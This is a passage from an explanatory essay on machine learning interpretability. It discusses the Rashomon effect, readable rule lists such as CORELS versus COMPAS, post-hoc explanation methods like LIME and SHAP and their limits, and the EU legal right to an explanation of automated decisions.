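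*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the correction largely removed the growth in similarity with model size for measures of the models' overall arrangement of items. Larger models were still more similar in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Two such models would both place the cat next to the lynx, but might differ in where they place cats as a group relative to vehicles.

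This result is also disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that the correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best score over many layers. They consider overall convergence an open question.

Even if all models learned the same concepts, that would not show that the concepts are human ones. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similarities between models' representations. More concretely, adversarial examples made in the usual way for one network fooled Nakkiran's newly trained network about half the time, which suggests that the two had learned some of the same features, ones that people cannot see.

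### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People may be able to learn some of a machine's concepts. Chess is a good test because players have spent centuries developing words for its ideas, while AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that simple programs could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations. The network therefore contains information about these concepts, but AlphaZero may not use it as a player would.

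In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack. They represented each concept as a weighted combination of the network's activations, and searched for combinations that use as few activations as possible to separate AlphaZero's top-rated line of play from worse lines.

Two filters then reduced the list. A concept had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human games. It also had to be teachable to another AI system that didn't have it. The researchers showed that system example positions and tested whether it got better at a task that required the concept.

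*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of a position where most players would capture with a rook on the right-hand side of the board and continue their attack there. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to c1, on White's back row, to regroup its pieces on the other side. According to its analysis, this was the only plan that kept White's advantage.

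Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, first tried to find the best moves in such positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations in examples of each concept. After this, all four found AlphaZero's move more often, and their comments indicated that they understood the plans behind the moves.

The study compared only four players with their own earlier results, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the particular concepts and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's style. It also filtered the concepts for teachability, so it can't show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The new concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles, and such combinations may be easier to learn than an idea with no human counterpart.

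The grandmasters learned from examples, much as children learn to recognise cats. Polanyi described this kind of knowledge, and a player may be able to use a concept well without being able to define it. That may be enough for someone who wants to predict what AlphaZero will do.

No one knows whether people can learn every important machine concept. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a model needs but nobody could ever understand, even with good explanations and tools. They conjecture, without offering an argument, that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a broad class of intelligent systems. They think that interpretability research depends on at least a weaker version of this conjecture.

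### New words for machine concepts

People may still need a name for a concept they can learn from examples before they can discuss it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that they want to teach machines. A useful word should be general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to carry precise information. Existing words can be too imprecise, which is also a problem for programs that translate a network's activations into text.

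Researchers tested whether new words could help people control language models by adding a word to a model's vocabulary and training the numbers that represent it. One such word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. A new word can therefore give people more precise control over a model. But length and variety are already human concepts, so the tests don't show that people can learn a machine's concept from a new word. A name for the idea behind AlphaZero's queen move would be a harder test, because people would first have to learn the idea from examples, as the grandmasters did.

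## When a simple model predicts as well as an opaque one

Courts and banks usually work with tables whose columns people chose and named, such as age, income and number of past offences. Each column means much more on its own than a single pixel of a photograph does. A neural network trained on such a table can be as hard to follow as one trained on photographs, but the opacity may come from the choice of model rather than the problem. To find out, researchers look for a readable model that predicts equally well.

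### Many models for the same data

A dataset rarely has one clearly best model. The statistician Breiman (2001) considered equations that use five of 30 available variables. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. As an illustration, he gave three equations that might be this close, and only one variable appears in more than one of them.

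Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories. He also found it in a small neural network, which he trained 100 times from different random starting weights. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

An explanation of one model may not hold for another that predicts equally well. Suppose that in a lender's records, people who have held their jobs longer also tend to pay on time. One model might use only years in the job and another only missed payments, and both might predict defaults equally well. An applicant rejected under both models would get two different reasons for the decision and two different answers about what would have changed it.

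Models that always make the same decisions can still differ in which inputs affect them most. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained networks to imitate the same expert decisions, starting from different random weights. A program checked the situations each network could reach and confirmed that some of the networks always chose the same action as one another. These networks still ranked the inputs differently by how strongly a small change in each one affected the output. Such differences can matter in altered environments, where combining several of the networks was more reliable than using a single one.

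Disagreements of this kind don't show that either explanation is wrong, though *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) says they raise the question of whether explanations are faithful. The clock and pizza networks both learned modular addition, and a single explanation for both would have been false for at least one. Breiman suggested avoiding the problem by combining many models into one, which often predicts better too. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that there may then be many equally good combinations.

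### The case for readable models

The other consequence is that one of the many good models may be simple. Breiman doubted this, and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. His evidence compared decision trees with random forests. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether a person is over 40, in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A random forest combines the votes of perhaps 100 trees, each built with some randomness. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. On handwritten digits, a single tree got 17.1% of the test cases wrong and a forest got 6.2% wrong.

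In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, says she thinks Breiman mistook a weakness of his software for a weakness of decision trees. His trees came from CART, a 1984 program that picks one question at a time and never goes back to check whether a different first question would have led to a better tree.

Rudin also argues that the Rashomon effect makes the dilemma unlikely, because a large and varied set of good models will probably include a simple one. The size of the set alone doesn't guarantee this, since short rules are rare among all possible classifiers, so the argument also needs simple models to lie close to complicated ones. There is usually a smoother curve near a wiggly one, and if every model close to a good model is also good, so is the smoother one. The condition fails for a task such as telling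 odd numbers from even ones, where a smoother function is wrong because the answer flips at every step.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the same idea to argue against adding a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one, as many companies do. Rudin argues that the second model must sometimes fail to match the first, because otherwise nobody would need the first. If the two match in 90% of cases, a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether their case is in the other 10%. Even a simple model that matches closely may use different features. For example, it could reproduce many predictions about re-arrest by using race when the original uses only age and criminal record, which are correlated with race.

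Rudin therefore wants readable models for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment. One proposed law would forbid opaque models wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well readable models perform on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the strong version as putting the burden on whoever deploys an opaque model to prove that no readable model is about as accurate. This is hard to prove in general, but a computer can prove it for certain kinds of rule.

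### Three rules for predicting re-arrest

American courts use a score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The company that owns it keeps the formula secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote a program called CORELS to look for a short alternative. They used records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years. A typical result was this list, where "yes" predicts a new charge:

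1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

They ran the program ten times, each time on nine-tenths of the records, and tested the resulting list on the rest. The lists varied slightly. Some had an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. On average, the lists were right 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS when a medium or high score counted as a yes. Always predicting "no" would have been right 54% of the time.

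The accuracy gap between the list and COMPAS is about 35 people out of 6,907. Each test set contained about 690 people, few enough that chance alone typically shifts an accuracy of 66.5% by 1.8 percentage points. There is therefore no detectable difference in accuracy between the two in these data.

The list explains each of its predictions completely. The second rule gives a 22-year-old man with two prior offences a "yes". He would have got a "no" if he had been 23 or had one fewer offence. But the list doesn't explain why people reoffend, and it is wrong about a third of them. Angelino and colleagues warn that it is not a causal model and shouldn't guide policy.

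The list is also no fairer than COMPAS. Both wrongly predict a new charge much more often for Black people than for white people. None of the program's lists used race, even when it was an available input. But anyone can read the list, see that it leaves out race, and look for the cause of the disparity in the inputs it does use, such as prior offences.

A shorter form is also less likely to contain a mistake. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

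COMPAS, though, is opaque because it is secret, so matching its accuracy doesn't show that a short list can match a complicated model. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could follow it if the company published it. The lists were also about as accurate as random forests on the same records, which is better evidence that simple models can match complicated ones.

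### How a computer can prove that a list is the best

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest score, which is the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus a small penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.005, an extra rule has to correct the predictions for about 31 of the 6,217 people in the training data to be worth including. Minimum description length uses the same kind of test.

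There are far too many lists to try them all, so the program rules out many at once. For example, if the first two rules of a list already make so many mistakes that it couldn't beat the best list found so far, even if all its later predictions were right, the program can discard every list that begins with those two rules. Once it has checked or discarded every list, it has proved that no list of this kind scores better than the best one it found. The proof covers only the training records and the conditions the program could choose from, about 122 here, so a different set of columns might allow a better list.

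Similar programs can find all the good trees instead of only the best one. Even with ten yes-or-no columns and at most four questions in a row, there are more than 9 × 10^20 possible trees. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) described the first program that lists every tree within a chosen margin of the best score. This score also combines errors with a penalty for size. For the Florida records and a margin of 15%, the program found about a trillion such trees.

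A complete list of the good trees helps with the problem of conflicting explanations. Xin and colleagues calculate how much each column matters in each tree and report the column's lowest and highest values. If a column matters in every tree, we learn something about the data. If it matters in only some, an explanation that mentions it may be true of one tree and false of another that is just as accurate.

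These searches have become much faster. The program in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) produces the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop at any point. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, save more time by estimating what a partial tree can achieve. Their program quickly finds a reasonably good way to complete the tree, and drops the partial tree if the result falls outside the margin. For one version of the Florida data, it took 0.09 seconds, compared with 7 for SORTeD and 65 for the program of Xin and colleagues. It also handled a table with 11 million rows in 40 minutes.

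The shortcut can miss good trees whose quick completion is poor. But on data sets where the full list was known, it found at least 98% of the good trees on average. Its best tree was as good as an exact search's on every data set where both programs finished.

The computation required is now a much weaker reason to settle for a bad tree or an opaque model. But these programs compare trees only with other trees. To find out whether a neural network or a forest would do better, someone still has to train one and test it.

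### Tables and pictures

In such comparisons, simple models have done best on tables with meaningful columns. One of Rudin's examples is a project, begun in 2007, to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. The data included dispatchers' notes and records of cables from the nineteenth century. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability.

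Credit scoring gave similar results. Bruce Hoadley, who designed scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman in 2001 that his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought this was an exception. In 2018 the same company, now called FICO, held a contest that required entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. One team won a prize with a readable model instead, and the opaque models were no more accurate. *VAR* (2025) also found that trees with few endpoints did about as well as more complex ones on test data from the Florida records.

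Rudin attributes these results to noise. Two people with the same age and record can have different outcomes, and no model given only those columns can predict both correctly. When the data are noisy, many of the finer patterns in a training set occur by chance and don't recur, so a complicated model gains little by learning them. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) cites proofs for specific cases that noisy data tend to allow many models that perform almost equally well. By contrast, a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and fine detail can help a classifier recognise it.

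Neural networks predict far better than simple models on raw images, sound and text. Noise can't fully explain when a simple model predicts as well as an opaque one. Modular addition has no noise, yet a short rule covers every case. Predicting from an X-ray whether a patient will get worse is noisy, but the input is raw pixels, where simple models do much worse. The columns of a table also matter, because whoever chose them had already done much of the work of finding useful features. A network that starts from pixels has to find those features itself.

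The evidence from tabular data is also mixed. In Breiman's tests, replacing a single CART tree with a random forest reduced the error only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes dataset, but from 5.9% to 2.9% on a breast cancer dataset with only nine columns. A better tree than CART's might have closed the breast cancer gap, but the claim that simple models suffice for tabular data has to be checked for each dataset.

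Rudin hopes for readable models of images too, and describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might match the bird's head to the head of one clay-coloured sparrow and its throat to the throat of another. It adds up these similarities to choose the species, and was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. A person can inspect this part of the actual computation. But the way the network measures similarity is also learned, and may use features that people have no words for.

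### What a readable model may cost

Babic and Cohen share Rudin's distrust of explanations supplied by a second model, but expect readable models to lose more accuracy. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) argues that the most accurate models for some tasks, including some in medicine, can't be made readable. Babic and Cohen would rather lawmakers face that trade-off openly than hide it behind unreliable explanations. Rudin had found no high-stakes task that needed a fully opaque model, though her experience was mainly with criminal justice, health records, power grids and finance. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from considering different tasks.

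Some critics go further and argue that wanting an explanation is a poor reason to accept any loss of accuracy. Suppose two protein clusters in images of tissue are both markers of cancer, and each is scored by the chance that it ranks a random cancerous cell above a random healthy one. One looks normal, even to a specialist, and scores 0.99. The other is big, black and ugly, and scores 0.989, so it gets one more pair in a thousand wrong. Doctors might find the ugly marker more convincing, but a patient should prefer the other. The critics conclude that if we wouldn't give up even 0.001 for an explanation that feels right, we shouldn't give up an unknown amount to make a model explainable.

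The patient should prefer the better marker, but the two models in the example are equally easy to explain. Each uses the general rule "cells with this cluster are usually cancerous", and one cluster merely looks more alarming. The example therefore shows that an explanation needn't match people's expectations, not that people can do without one.

The example also assumes that the score of 0.99 will hold for future patients. Rudin mentions a network for X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of machine. A network like that can score well on a test set from the same hospitals and then fail when a hospital buys new equipment. In the manhole project, a readable model helped engineers find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions. So a small measured advantage for an opaque model may not last. If the advantage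 persists in new hospitals and is large enough to save lives, it is a strong reason to use the opaque model.

### The argument from expert systems

For large language models, the opposing case is more ambitious. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, relies on a comparison with expert systems, the leading approach to AI in the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned what they said into if-then rules for a computer. The argument goes as follows:

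1. Suppose someone could fully explain a language model.
2. The explanation would be a set of readable rules that gives the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such set of rules exists.

The problem is that "expert system" means different things in the third and fourth steps. In the third it means any possible set of readable rules, but the evidence for the fourth is forty years of experience with expert systems, so there it covers only the ones people have built. A set of rules that matched a language model on every input would be exactly as capable as the model, however badly earlier sets had done. Breiman made a similar mistake when he judged all decision trees by the ones CART could find.

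The history shows that specialists couldn't produce good enough rules by describing what they know. That fits Polanyi's remark, which Cheng also cites, that people know more than they can tell. But rules can also come from a computer search, as the list for predicting re-arrest did.

Cheng also argues that language and logic are discrete, while a network works with continuous quantities that all affect one another. But a digital computer stores each of the network's weights in a fixed number of bits, so the network's code and weights are already a complete, though unreadable, set of discrete rules. Whether a much shorter set exists is an open question, and the failure of expert systems doesn't settle it.

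Even if no short set of rules covers everything a language model does, such rules may still cover some of what makes it valuable. The lender's 500-bit rule, for instance, had exceptions but covered nearly every decision. Cheng accepts that partial explanations of networks are useful, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they leave out everything valuable.

Cheng also argues that neither the model itself nor a larger model could supply the explanation, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a model from fully describing itself and the larger model would need explaining in turn. But Gödel's theorem limits what formal systems can prove, and even a very short program can print its own complete text. The larger model wouldn't need explaining either, as long as people could check its answer. For example, anyone can test the re-arrest list against the Florida records without knowing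 how CORELS found it.

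## Explaining a single prediction after the fact

A bank that relies on an opaque model can't give a short rule that covers all its decisions, but an applicant usually wants to know about only one. Computer scientists have developed many methods that explain a trained model's output for a single input. LIME, SHAP and sufficient reasons give quite different explanations, and all of them can miss the rule behind an output even when that rule is one sentence long.

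### A simple model near one input

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME in 2016. It needs one input and a model that it can run, but it doesn't need the model's weights. It returns a short list of features with a number for each. (In this literature, a feature is usually one part of the input, such as a person's income or a single pixel.) LIME works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by changing the numbers in a loan application slightly or greying out patches of a photograph.
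2. Run the model on every copy and record its scores.
3. Fit a simple model to these scores, usually a weighted sum of the features, and give more importance to copies that are close to the original.
4. Report the weights of that sum.

The result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose a lender's score rises by one point per €1,000 of income up to €40,000 and then stays level, and an applicant earns €35,000. If the copies stay within €3,000 of that income, the fitted line rises by one point per €1,000. If they are spread evenly up to €20,000 either way and all count equally, it rises by only 0.68. An extra €10,000 would add 5 points to the applicant's score, but the narrow fit predicts 10 and the wide fit 6.8. The wide fit is closer for that increase, but the narrow fit is exactly right for a small one, so anyone using LIME has to know which changes they want to ask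 about.

### Sharing out the credit

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide a team's earnings among its members. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses his method to divide credit for a prediction among a model's features. It takes the model, one input and a baseline of other inputs for comparison, often the training data, and assigns each feature a credit. The credits add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baseline.

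To calculate Shapley values, we start with the average output over the baseline. We then fix the features at the applicant's values one at a time, while the remaining features vary as they do in the baseline, and record how much each step changes the average. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from fixing it, taken over all possible orders. With 20 features there are more than a million sets of features, so SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample.

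When features are correlated, we can fill in the ones that aren't fixed yet in two ways. Suppose a model copies the first of two bits and ignores the second, and the two bits are always equal in the data. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so we have a credit of 0.5 to divide between the bits. If we fill in each bit independently, the first bit gets all of it, but we have to run the model on inputs such as (1, 0) that never occur. If we fill in only combinations that do occur, each bit gets 0.25, even though the model ignores the second.

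*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that crediting single features fails even for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes crediting whole groups instead. In the two-bit example, the pair gets 0.5 either way. Crediting the pair removes the disagreement but no longer shows that the model uses only one of the bits.

### Enough to fix the output

A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the output, whatever the other values are. People usually want the smallest such set. In the list for predicting re-arrest, a 19-year-old man's age and sex are enough for a "yes", whatever his record. If he has five prior offences, that number alone is also enough, so one prediction can have several sufficient reasons.

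Unlike a LIME weight, a sufficient reason guarantees the prediction for every possible combination of the remaining values. But it doesn't show which changes would alter the prediction. If this man were 30, the first reason would no longer apply, but the prediction would still be "yes" because of his record.

### A rule that the explanations miss

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. This rule covers strings of any length and implies that flipping one bit always changes the parity, while flipping two never does.

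Take a model that computes parity for two bits, with the input (1, 0) and a baseline in which all four possible inputs are equally likely. The average outputs are:

| Bits fixed at their values | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| First bit only | 0.5 |
| Second bit only | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

The bit we fix first adds nothing, and the bit we fix second adds 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives each bit a Shapley value of 0.25.

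With n bits, the average stays at 0.5 until we fix the last one. Each bit comes last in 1/n of the orders, so its credit is 0.5/n when the parity is odd and −0.5/n when it is even. With ten bits, the credits are all 0.05 or all −0.05, regardless of which bits are ones. The only sufficient reason is the whole input, since one missing bit leaves the parity undecided.

Some other rules give the same explanations as parity. For three bits with the input (1, 1, 1), parity and a majority vote, which outputs whichever value is more common, both give each bit a Shapley value of 1/6, even though flipping one bit changes the parity but not the majority. The two rules have different sufficient reasons, because any two of the ones are enough to fix the majority, while parity depends on all three bits. But ten-bit parity has the same sufficient reason as a password check that outputs 1 only for a single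 ten-bit code. When the input is that code, the only sufficient reason under either rule is the whole input.

LIME does no better. If it makes copies of the input by flipping each of ten bits with a probability of 10%, the best-fitting weighted sum changes by only 0.13 for each flipped bit, although flipping one bit changes the output by 1. A weighted sum can't represent how a second flip cancels the first.

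If the only sufficient reason for the output on each of the 1,024 ten-bit inputs is the whole input, then flipping any bit of any input must change the output. Someone who knew this about every input could work out the rule. But one explanation covers only its own input and the ten inputs that differ from it by one bit. No single explanation contains the general rule, because the rule describes how the outputs for different inputs are related.

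A single prediction can also have a short explanation when the model as a whole has none. Suppose the lender with twenty yes-or-no questions refuses everyone who is currently bankrupt and decides all other cases by looking them up in a random table. The table has 524,288 entries, and no short rule describes it. The lender can still give a bankrupt applicant a complete reason in one sentence, and the same sentence covers half of all possible forms. But if the applicant asks what would happen after the bankruptcy ends, the lender can answer only by looking up the case in the table.

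### An impossibility theorem

People often read a positive credit as a sign that increasing a feature would increase the output, and a credit near zero as a sign that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that neither conclusion follows in general. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, which means that the credits add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline.
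- The method is linear. If the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own function.
- The feature can take more than a few values, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with very different behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

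SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. Integrated gradients moves step by step from a baseline input to the real one and adds up each feature's effect along the way.

Two models with one feature show how the proof works. Suppose applicants' years in their current job are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and one applicant has 5. Model A's score is the number of years, capped at 6. Model B's score is 10 minus the number of years, also capped at 6. Both models give this applicant a score of 5 and have an average score of 4.2, so any complete method gives the applicant's years a credit of 0.8. But one more year would raise the score by a point under model A and lower it by a point under model B.

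Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any credit assigned to a feature, some model has both. A user who sees only the credit therefore can't tell whether the model's score rises or falls as the feature increases. In the worst case, any test based on the credit is no better than a coin flip, because it detects a real effect no more often than it raises a false alarm.

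One of their examples is a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the trials' results. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because a criterion is either in force or not, but a criterion with a Shapley value of zero can still affect the result. Suppose a trial's result is 1 with two criteria in force, 0 with either one alone, and 3 with neither, and the baseline treats all four cases as equally likely. When both are in force, each has a Shapley value of exactly zero, yet dropping either one changes the result from 1 to 0.

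The theorem leaves open whether ordinary training produces such awkward models. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tables and three collections of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and tested whether the credit given to that feature could be used to tell which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simpler methods based on the slope of the output were sometimes much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

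The results for tables are more worrying than the results for images. In the image tests, the researchers treated each pixel as a feature, and few people want to know what happens if one pixel changes. A rejected applicant, however, does want to know which way to change an income or a debt. A credit of 0.8 is still a correct statement about how the applicant compares with the average, but it is a mistake to use it to decide which way to make that change.

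We can directly test what a feature does by changing it and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a model whose output can't change faster than its input. Suppose we want to detect whether a change of up to 5% in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs find such an effect 92% of the time for a single feature. For ten features that may change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, it takes about 20,000 runs to reach roughly 90%. Rerunning the model is reliable, but it gives answers one at a time without a rule that connects them.

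### Heat maps that ignored the network

For photographs, many methods return a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the output. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroyed everything the network had learned, so a map that explained the network's decision should have changed completely.

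The maps from some methods changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed and still clearly outlined the object. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training. People had found such maps convincing because the outlines matched what they saw in the photographs.

This test can only rule methods out. A map that changes when the weights change depends on the network in some way, but it may still highlight the wrong pixels. The test is now a standard first check, and the failures it found were in particular methods from that time.

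### Why the smallest reason is hard to find

A sufficient reason can also take too long to compute. To check whether five of twenty yes-or-no answers determine a network's output, a computer can try all 32,768 combinations of the other fifteen. With 300 answers there are too many combinations to try, and there is good evidence that no method is fast for every network.

The argument uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. We can turn any formula into a network of similar size that outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. We then try one combination. If the output is 1, we have the answer. If it is 0, we ask whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for that 0, in other words whether the output is 0 whatever the inputs are. If it is, no combination makes the formula true. A fast way to check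 sufficient reasons would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly, and that would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. ("Fast" here means in polynomial time.)

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still, and Pablo Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that it can be hard even for readable models. In a decision tree, the answers along the path that a case follows are always enough to fix the prediction, but some may be unnecessary. A computer can quickly remove answers until every remaining one is needed, but a different set might be smaller. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no method can do it quickly for every tree unless P = NP. The task is easy for a weighted sum with a cut-off. We fix values one at a time, starting with the one whose change could move the total furthest toward the cut-off, and stop when the remaining values can't push the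 total across it.

These results concern the worst case, and many particular models may be easy to explain. We can also accept a reason if the prediction stays the same for, say, 95% of random changes to the other values, a percentage that a computer can estimate by sampling. One answer is still enough to explain the bankrupt applicant's prediction, but parity still requires every bit, because leaving out even one reduces the percentage from 100% to 50%.

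### Which question a partial answer serves

One defence of these methods is that their critics expect too much from them. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, list seven questions someone might ask about a spam filter, including why it marked one email as spam, how it works, why it disagrees with the user, and what distinguishes spam from normal email in general. They argue that current methods answer only questions that amount to asking how to represent the model as a simple function of interpretable attributes.

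*Explaining Any ML Model?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the 2024 paper, notes that there may be no accurate function of this kind. It also counts "Why is this email spam?" among the questions that current methods leave unanswered, because it takes the question to be about how training produced the filter. But a user who asks this more likely wants to know what about the email mattered, which is the question LIME and SHAP address. The 2024 version allows for this reading and gives the example of altering a few words until the filter lets the email through.

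In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends partial explanations by comparing them with the reasons people give. We accept that a judge passed a light sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful, without asking what happened in her brain. Zerilli argues that this kind of explanation is often sufficient to assess whether an automated decision is justified, provided it also lets people track the system's behaviour.

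The defence supports some explanations of single predictions and counts against others, depending mostly on whether they meet the second condition. "The model refused the loan because it took the applicant to be bankrupt" meets it, because the lender's model refuses every bankrupt applicant. A credit of 0.8 for years in a job doesn't, because it is consistent both with a model that raises an applicant's score for long service and with one that lowers it.

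Experiments with users are the most direct test of explanations, and their results are mixed. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal asked people to predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. LIME helped people predict outputs for tabular data but didn't clearly help for text, and people's ratings of an explanation didn't indicate how much it had helped them.

A 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing problems. On their own, they were right 73% of the time. A good model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and adding heat maps to explain the predictions brought the gain to 4.4. The study also tested deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points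 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One of the main reasons for wanting explanations is to notice when a model is using a bad rule, and the heat maps didn't reliably help clinicians do that.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. People and AI together did not perform significantly better or worse when the system gave an explanation. This result is an average over many kinds of task and explanation, so a particular explanation may still help with a particular question. Organisations that rely on an explanation should therefore test it with the people who will use it.

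### The legal right to an explanation

In the European Union, people have a legal right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The European Court of Justice defined this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet explained only that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

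An expert for the court in Vienna proposed that the firm disclose its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated the same way. The European Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm must instead explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used, so that she can contest the decision. A complicated system does not excuse a firm from this duty.

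The judgment distinguishes an explanation from a record of the computation, much as the column argument for the repeated ones differs from the five rows of a long multiplication. The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made, so a simple second model that reaches the same decision from different data would seem not to be enough, even if it is easy to read.

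The European Court of Justice suggests that one acceptable answer is to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. The two models of years in a job show that Shapley values don't provide this information, but a firm can get it by rerunning its model on changed data. The Court does not require a general rule for the whole model, so a firm can comply even if its model has none.

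A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. The judgment rules out blanket exclusions like the one in Austrian law, which normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

Under the EU's AI Act, people can also ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. For most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, this right covers decisions that rely on the system and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Since the right in the Austrian case concerns fully automated decisions, Article 86 should matter most where a person decides with the help of an AI system.

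As of December 2026, Article 86 is in force but has no practical effect. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general application date, and the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, left Article 86 unchanged. But it postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and for Annex III systems they now apply from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a presentation about the original proposal, explained that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody yet has a duty to give the explanations that Article 86 requires.

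## Measuring how much of a network an explanation covers

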